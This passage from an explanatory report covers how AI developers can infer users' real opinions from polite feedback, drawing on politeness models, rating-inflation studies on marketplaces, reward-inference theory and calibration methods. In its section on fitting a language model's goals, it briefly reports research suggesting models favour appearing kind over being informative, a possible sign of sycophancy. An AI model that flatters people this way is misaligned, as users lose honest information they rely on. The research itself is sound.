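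The models also hedged more than people did when the work was good. This could cause errors if a developer estimates P(c | v, g) by asking a language model what a critic would say. People in the study tended to hedge less as their opinion of the work rose, so a hedge is some evidence of a fault. A system that expects people to hedge about good work as often as a model does would give that evidence too little weight and overestimate approval. This is an inference from the models' replies, and Zhao and Hawkins did not test it.

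#### Fitting the goals of a language model

The weights in the politeness model can also describe how a language model balances honesty and kindness. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated these weights for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using scenarios like Ann and Bob's. When the models could reason briefly before answering, φ rose by about 0.23, meaning they presented themselves as more honest and less kind. More reasoning made no clear further difference.

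Models told to be informative or kind shifted their weights in the expected direction, but more sharply than people given the same goals did. When told to make someone feel good, the models put a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on both information and the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues suggest this pattern could be a sign of sycophancy.

*Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* found a similar difference with an artificial language. People favoured the polite form that worked best but drifted towards the one they had recently seen others use, while language models relied almost entirely on their instructions. Language models playing polite users are therefore likely to be more uniform and more extreme than real users, and a correction that works on them could easily be too strong for people.

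Murthy and colleagues also followed two small open models through training on human or synthetic preferences. Models trained on Anthropic's human preference data, which emphasises harmlessness, tended to give more weight to kindness than those trained on a synthetic dataset designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the data.

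A developer could in principle fit the same weights to a user's comments and use them to interpret that user's praise. But the method needs a fixed list of possible remarks, and the researchers ran into technical problems when they tried to extend it to free text.

### Language models that read polite speech

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can recognise hidden criticism. In the study, a language model sorted 135 pieces of feedback from Zhao and Hawkins's data into Brown and Levinson's categories. It recognised all 31 blunt comments but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones.

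Li and colleagues attribute this to the model not knowing what the speaker thought, which the people who labelled the comments did know. If a speaker rated a recital 0 out of 3 and said "It was interesting", the labellers could tell that this was off-record criticism. The model had only the words, which could equally have come from someone who was interested.

The result is still discouraging for reward inference, because a deployed system doesn't have the speaker's private rating either. But it doesn't show that the model would have overestimated the speaker's approval, since the task was to name a politeness strategy, not estimate a rating. The test also included only 14 off-record comments, so the model's true success rate on them could be as high as about a third.

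Asking for a single label may also be the wrong test. Suppose critics say "It was interesting" about 20% of the work they rate at 0 hearts, 15% at 1, 8% at 2 and 5% at 3 (these figures are invented). If the four ratings are equally common, work that receives this remark has a 73% chance of being rated at one heart or fewer, and its average rating is 0.96. A system could learn from that estimate without deciding whether the remark was criticism.

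Sometimes too little of the criticism survives for any reader to recover it. Li and colleagues studied language models playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to expose the werewolves among them, and had a model rewrite the players' accusations politely. In one off-record (indirect) version, a direct accusation became a remark that others could decide what "that pattern usually means". Two of the researchers both judged that the meaning had survived in only 1 of 13 off-record rewrites, compared with 11 of the 13 that added friendliness. They often disagreed about individual rewrites, so these counts are rough.

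When the accusation stayed explicit, friendly wording had no clear effect on how the other players voted across thousands of replayed game days, and it hardly changed how much they trusted the speaker. This suggests that adding warmth may not mislead a language model much as long as the critic still states the fault, although all the players used the same model.

#### Suspicious readers

A system can also find hostility or politeness where there is none. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on insults disguised as courtesy in a Chinese historical drama. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, with 73% compared with 52% for GPT-5, but scored only 58% on predicting how each listener would react. These insults are deliberate attacks rather than kindly softened criticism, but both require a reader to look past friendly words.

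The researchers also added a textbook definition of mock politeness to the prompt, and the accuracy of all three models they tested fell by 5 to 16 points. Telling a model that users often hide their complaints behind praise may not help either, because it could make the model suspicious of sincere praise. Adding an expert's commentary on the scene raised one model's accuracy from 66% to 85%, but the commentary largely explained what the speaker meant.

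Hedges are another likely source of overcorrection. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts found that a language model reliably recognised politeness in words such as "please" and "thank you", but often gave too much weight to "I think", "maybe" and "could you". A system that does this could mistake a user's real uncertainty for tact and infer a complaint she never had.

A signed-error audit would test understanding more directly, especially if the model had to give a probability for each possible private rating. The test should include plenty of sincere praise and honest hesitation as well as softened criticism. Otherwise, a model that assumes the worst about every comment could score very well.

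## Collecting franker criticism and calibrating the scores

No reader can recover a complaint the critic never wrote down, so a developer may gain more by changing how they ask for feedback than by interpreting it better. The best field evidence comes from online marketplaces, which have tried new feedback forms on tens of thousands of customers at a time. Those customers were rating people whose income often depended on their ratings, so the effects could be smaller when people rate an AI system.

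### Private ratings collected by a third party

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. After each job, the employer publicly rates the freelancer out of five stars. The platform also began asking employers, "Would you hire this freelancer again, if you had a similar project?", and promised not to show the answers to freelancers or other employers.

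| Private answer | Share of employers | Gave four or more stars in public |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | Nearly all |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28% |

By these figures, about half of the employers who privately said they probably or definitely wouldn't rehire a freelancer still gave four or more stars in public. Employers almost never gave a good private answer and a bad public rating. But dissatisfied employers gave only about 8% of the public ratings of four stars or more, so a developer who distrusted every good rating would usually be wrong.

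Part of the gap may come from the questions themselves. The star ratings cover qualities such as skill and keeping to a schedule, and an employer might admire someone's work but find them too expensive to hire again.

Filippas and colleagues explain the gap with a simple rule. After a bad experience, an employer gives a good public rating anyway if

b ≤ c × Δw

Here b is what the employer gains from being honest, Δw is the pay the freelancer would lose from a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss the employer also feels, through guilt or fear of reprisals.

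A later policy change made it possible to test this. In March 2015 the platform began publishing each freelancer's average private score, updating it only after every five new ratings so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which rating. Private scores immediately began to rise, while the sentiment of employers' written comments changed little. The gap between the two grew by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale.

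That change is small, but it happened even though freelancers still couldn't identify their critics. Filippas and colleagues therefore think employers were mostly reluctant to harm freelancers, rather than afraid of reprisals. They also mention that freelancers may have started telling employers how much the private scores mattered.

A confidential form may not produce frank criticism if critics believe that a low score will hurt someone. A user who imagines an engineer losing a bonus might rate generously even in private. Most chatbot users probably don't think of anyone like that, which would put Δw close to zero. Filippas and colleagues also expect less inflation when people rate products than when they rate each other.

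The platform was a third party, which may have made employers franker, but it asked the questions both before and after it published the scores. The study therefore can't show how much it matters who asks. The evidence about who asks comes from small experiments, such as the same-computer experiment, whose result later studies mostly failed to replicate, and the one in Bangalore, where people favoured the interviewer's own phone. A developer could hire an outside firm that doesn't reveal whose system it is testing. This would cost more and make it harder to ask a user later what a comment meant.

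Some people also skip private questions. About 81% of the employers who left a public rating answered the private question, and those who did gave higher public ratings than employers overall. The private answers therefore probably understate dissatisfaction. They contain no explanation, so a developer who collects only private ratings will know that users dislike an ending but not why.

### Hiding each side's review from the other

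Some critics are gentle because they fear criticism in return. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) describes a randomised experiment that Airbnb ran on this in 2014. In one group, guests and hosts could read each other's reviews straight away. In the other, Airbnb hid both reviews until each side had written one or the time limit had passed.

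Hiding the reviews reduced the share of guests' ratings that were five stars from 74% to 73% and raised the share of their reviews with negative text from 13% to 14%. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, describe the change in text as a 12% increase, which makes one or two extra critical reviews per hundred sound like a bigger change than it is.

Guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, because they could no longer punish a host who had criticised them. Less retaliation raises the average rating and less flattery lowers it, so a developer who looks only at the average could miss much of the improvement in honesty.

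Unusually, this design increased the number of reviews, because people were curious to see what the other side had written. But Fradkin and colleagues found no evidence that the franker reviews reduced adverse selection, where poor sellers win business because buyers can't tell them from good ones.

Chatbots don't usually publish reviews of their users, so the design mainly suits paid raters, whose employers often grade their work. An employer could collect raters' comments on the system before telling them their grades, so that raters don't soften their criticism in the hope of a better grade.

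#### Paying people who stay silent

When guests hadn't reviewed their stay after many days, Airbnb also offered half of them a $25 coupon for a review. According to Holtz and Fradkin, the offer raised the review rate by 70% and cut the share of five-star ratings by eight percentage points, which suggests that the guests who had stayed silent were less satisfied on average.

*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin's account of the coupon experiment, reports that the extra reviews were less closely related to quality than ordinary reviews, and that guests ended up with worse matches. A developer should therefore judge a way of collecting comments by how well the comments predict private judgements, because a method can produce more criticism without making it more accurate.

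### Comparisons and clearer answer choices

A user who says "I prefer the second ending" has criticised the first one without calling it bad. Comparing two outputs also avoids some of the response styles that distort ratings. But someone who privately rates the endings −6 and −5 will make the same choice as someone who rates them +5 and +6, so the developer can't tell from the choice whether either ending was good enough. A follow-up question, such as whether the user would keep the chosen ending as it is, would help. The choice also doesn't show why the user preferred that ending.

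*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) provides the closest field evidence, although its participants compared a freelancer with people they had hired before, rather than two pieces of work side by side. For 90 days, a large online labour market added an optional question to its private feedback form. It randomly assigned clients to different versions of the question, each with six possible answers, which the researchers scored from 0 to 5.

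| Version of the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 5 | 4.59 |
| Adjectives, from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Comparison with other freelancers the client had hired | 3.76 |
| The same comparison, with a promise that it wouldn't affect the freelancer's score | 3.78 |

On the number scale, 80.6% of ratings were a perfect 5, while at most 35.8% of answers on any verbal scale were the top option. Adjectives lowered the average slightly more than comparisons did, so the improvement seems to come from giving each answer a clear meaning rather than from comparison itself. The promise made no detectable difference, perhaps because the form was already private.

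Clients were also more likely to hire a freelancer again after choosing the top comparison, "Best Freelancer I've Hired", than after giving a 5. But they almost never rehired anyone they had given less than a 5, so the number scale already revealed dissatisfaction well, provided the platform treated a 4 as a bad rating. The verbal scales mostly helped separate excellent freelancers from acceptable ones.

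Verbal scales have their own problems. Clients tended to choose whichever option came first when the order was random. Ratings relative to past experience also depend on what that experience was, so a user who has tried only poor chatbots might call a mediocre response the best yet.

### Asking for the next change

Developers can also ask critics what to change next. Doctors in Toronto do something similar in short coaching assessments, each based on watching a trainee with a patient. Branfield Day, Rassos and colleagues studied the comments on communication skills that one group of first-year trainees received. They found that 94% of the assessments contained written feedback, and most comments used coaching phrases such as "don't forget to" and "next steps are", followed by specific suggestions.

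The doctors still hedged constantly, apparently to protect their relationship with the trainee, but a hedged suggestion can still be useful if it's specific. If a doctor writes, "Perhaps you might consider asking about allergies a little earlier", the trainee knows what to do next time, even if it's unclear how much the mistake mattered. Branfield Day and colleagues didn't compare these forms with forms that ask for a general opinion, so their study can't show how many of the suggestions were due to the request.

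Specific suggestions are valuable because a model can act on them. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, feedback that explained the solution helped a small model much more than feedback that only identified a problem.

Teaching critics to write better comments may be less effective. Sekar, Ehrenberger and colleagues (2024), in *What/Why/When/Where/How Framework and Faculty Development Workshop*, gave doctors in Pittsburgh a one-hour class on writing useful evaluations, which included advice to name next steps for improvement. The usefulness of the doctors' real evaluations rose from 13.7 to 15.0 out of 24, mostly because they gave more context. Their suggestions for next steps didn't clearly improve, even in a practice evaluation right after the class.

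Only 17 doctors had real evaluations from both before and after the class, and the study had no comparison group. Sekar and colleagues suggest putting the framework on the evaluation form, where doctors would see it as they write. A chatbot's interface could likewise display the question "What one change would improve this story most?" beside the comment box.

The main drawback is that a suggestion doesn't reveal the user's overall opinion. Someone who loves a story may still name a change because the form has a field for one, and someone who hates it may name only the problem that is easiest to fix. The form should accept "nothing" as an answer and include a private rating. Each extra question will probably make some people quit before they finish.

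### How accurate the model of the critic must be

Better feedback forms will reduce politeness but not remove it, so a developer still needs a model of how critics' words relate to their opinions. That model will be partly wrong, and most research on the consequences of such errors concerns machines that use people's actions, rather than their comments, to infer what they want.

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

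Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a similar result but think that such cases are unlikely in practice. Their example needs a person who departs from the model in precisely the actions that the machine happened to observe. Under less contrived conditions, they prove that

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far people's real behaviour, π*, departs from the assumed behaviour, π̃. The constant c is larger when behaviour gives stronger evidence about the reward.

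In the simplest model of politeness, comments score δ points above the critic's private judgement on average, with random scatter of variance σ². If the system assumes no inflation, D is δ²/2σ² and c is 1/σ², so the right side is δ² and the system's error is at most δ points. If a developer misjudges politeness by 1 point, the inferred approval will be wrong by up to 1 point, and halving the misjudgement halves that limit.

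But the result depends on the condition that, roughly, once a remark becomes less likely as the critic's opinion rises, it doesn't become more likely again at still higher opinions. Politeness could break this condition, for example if people said "Lovely story" sincerely about good stories and out of pity about hopeless ones, but seldom about those in between.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The system inferred the reward more accurately when the assumed model of the players was closer to how they flew, and small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the inferred reward.

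Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that assuming the wrong kind of behaviour harms reward inference much more than the irrational behaviour itself does. If the same is true of comments, wrongly assuming that critics are frank may distort the inferred reward more than their politeness does.

A system can misinterpret criticism if it is wrong about what else the critic could have said. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), this error can in the worst case make a robot learn the opposite of what someone wants. Suppose a critic would never call a stranger's story "bad" and says "fine" instead. A system that assumes "bad" was an option will take "fine" as evidence that the story wasn't bad. Forms with fixed answers reduce this problem because the developer knows every option, although a polite critic may still feel unable to choose the lowest one.

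Collecting more comments may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a bias shared by many raters can survive averaging and influence the trained model, though it illustrates this with assumed numbers, not measurements. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses how feedback that is biased in some situations limits what a system can learn from a restricted number of questions, and how a "calibration oracle" can overcome those limits. A sample of private ratings might serve as a rough, practical substitute for such an oracle.

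### Calibrating with known judgements

Calibration means adjusting scores with a sample of comments for which the developer knows the private judgement. All the numbers in the rest of this part are invented. Suppose private judgements and literal sentiment scores both run from −10 to +10. Comments on stories that critics privately judge −6 have an average literal score of +1, and comments on stories they judge +6 have an average of +8. If z is the literal score and v is the private judgement, the line through these points is

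z = 4.5 + (7/12)v

When critics feel neutral about a story, their comments therefore score +4.5 on average, not 0. To turn a score into a judgement, the developer can reverse the formula:

v = (12/7)(z − 4.5)

A comment scored +4 becomes −0.9, so what looked like clear approval was probably mild disapproval.

A real calibration needs more than two levels of quality, because the relationship between quality and score may not be linear. Calibration also can't separate opinions that produce the same comment or rating. In the labour market studied by Filippas and colleagues, more than 80% of recent public ratings were above 4.75 stars, and they point out that statistical corrections can't recover information lost in this way.

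#### Predicting the judgement from the score

Reversing the line works for averages but can produce large errors for single comments, which vary in tone for many reasons besides the critic's opinion. Suppose private judgements average 0 with a standard deviation of 4.8, and comment scores vary around the line with a standard deviation of 2.8. Half of the variation in scores then comes from differences of opinion and half from noise.

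The reversed line treats all the variation as opinion. It converts a comment scored −3 into a judgement of −12.9, which is below the bottom of the scale. Its typical error is 4.8 points, no better than guessing 0 every time.

The developer should instead use regression to predict the private judgement from the score. This gives

v = 0.86(z − 4.5)

which is half as steep as the reversed line. A comment scored −3 now becomes −6.4, and one scored +4 becomes −0.4. The typical error falls to 3.4 points. The regression is more cautious because an unusually harsh comment often reflects chance as well as a low opinion.

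This caution causes a problem when the developer combines comments. Stories privately judged −6 get an average estimate of −3, and averaging separate estimates from a hundred comments would still give about −3. It's better to average the literal scores first and then convert that average with a regression fitted to averages. With 16 comments from different people who all privately judge a story −6, the average estimate would then be −5.6.

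The calibration sample should also have the usual mix of good and bad work. If the developer included extra bad stories to measure the errors on them, those stories should get less weight in the regression. Otherwise the regression will overestimate how common bad work is and score sincere praise too low.

### Raters and groups with few comments

Some of the remaining error comes from differences between raters. Baseball scouts also differ in how they rate players on a 20-to-80 scale. Garg and Johari note that teams may use sophisticated systems to calibrate each scout, but that online platforms may not be able to do the same for individual buyers. An AI developer may have the same difficulty, with only one or two comments from each user.

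Partial pooling corrects each rater by an amount that depends on how much evidence there is about them. Suppose raters' average errors differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while the errors on one rater's comments vary with a standard deviation of 3. Together these make up the typical error of about 3.4. If the developer has private ratings for n of a rater's comments, the share of the rater's average error to correct is

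1.5² / (1.5² + 3²/n)

For example, suppose that the calibrated scores overestimate Maya's approval by an average of 3 points.

| Comments with a private rating | Share corrected | Points subtracted from Maya's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 80% | 2.4 |

The developer corrects little of the 3-point error after one comment, when it could easily be chance, and more after 16, when it is probably a habit. Without correcting for individuals, the system would keep overrating whatever Maya criticises, but correcting the full 3 points after a single comment would often make her scores less accurate.

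The same method works for groups, such as people writing in a particular language. A new user starts with the group's correction and gradually gets their own. The number of people in the group's sample matters more than the number of comments. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points between groups and 1.5 points between people within a group, a sample of five people justifies correcting only 36% of the group's apparent error, however many comments each has written. Limiting the correction this way avoids treating one effusive user as typical of everyone who writes in Spanish.

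### Testing the calibrated scores

Before fitting anything, the developer should set aside private ratings from some users for testing. The data should be split by person, because if the same person's comments are in both the training and test data, the test will partly measure how well the system has learned that person's habits rather than how well it will do with new users.

The developer should then check the signed error at each level of quality, separately for each group of users. Even a correct regression will overestimate bad work and underestimate good work, here by 3 points for stories judged −6 or +6. An error of +5 on the worst work would suggest that the calibration has not corrected for all the politeness.

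Grouping comments by their estimated scores also helps. Among comments that the system converts to −4, the private ratings should average about −4. If they average −4 for one language and −1 for another, the system is treating people who write in the latter as more critical than they are.

A small test could easily miss such differences. Measuring the average error to within about half a point takes around 90 comments for each combination of group and quality level, so a test with two groups and three quality levels would need about 540.

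#### Checking blunt critics

Blunt critics need a separate check because a correction designed for polite people can distort their scores. If a blunt user means exactly what she says, the regression turns a comment that scores +4 into −0.4 and one that scores −6 into −9. The developer could find such users by looking for people whose literal scores already match their private ratings, or could recruit people and ask them to be frank.

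If the calibrated scores are less accurate than the literal ones for these critics, the developer should reduce the correction for them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) found that allowing for raters' biases improved reward learning even when the system detected those biases imperfectly. But it also warns that letting a language model decide what is true despite a person's explicit feedback could be paternalistic. A user who plainly says she likes a story should seldom have her opinion overruled because other people are polite.

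#### Testing again after a change

Calibration can become outdated when the AI system improves. Suppose users' average private judgement rises from 0 to +3, but they express each opinion as before. The old regression would still convert a comment scored +4 into −0.4, while a new one would give +1.1. Every estimate from the old regression would be 1.5 points too low, and the developer might underestimate the improvement.

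The way people use words and ratings can also change over time. Filippas and colleagues found that employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. They also trained a program on early reviews to predict stars from the text. By 2016 it predicted an average of 4.25 stars, but employers were giving 4.86.

Such changes can happen quickly. On the same platform, average ratings rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in the three months after a new rating system began in 2007. Garg and Johari found no overall increase on their verbal scales over a similar period, but estimated that the ratings of very active clients might rise by a full point after 100 ratings. A developer should therefore repeat the test every few months, even if the system and its users seem unchanged.

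A new gap between comments and ratings could mean that people have become kinder in their comments or harsher in their ratings. To tell which, the developer can include the same few stories in every test and ask new users to rate them privately and comment on them. If the comments become warmer while the private ratings stay the same, people are probably softening their criticism more. If the private ratings change instead, the developer's measure of private judgement has shifted, and correcting the comments to match it could introduce a new error.
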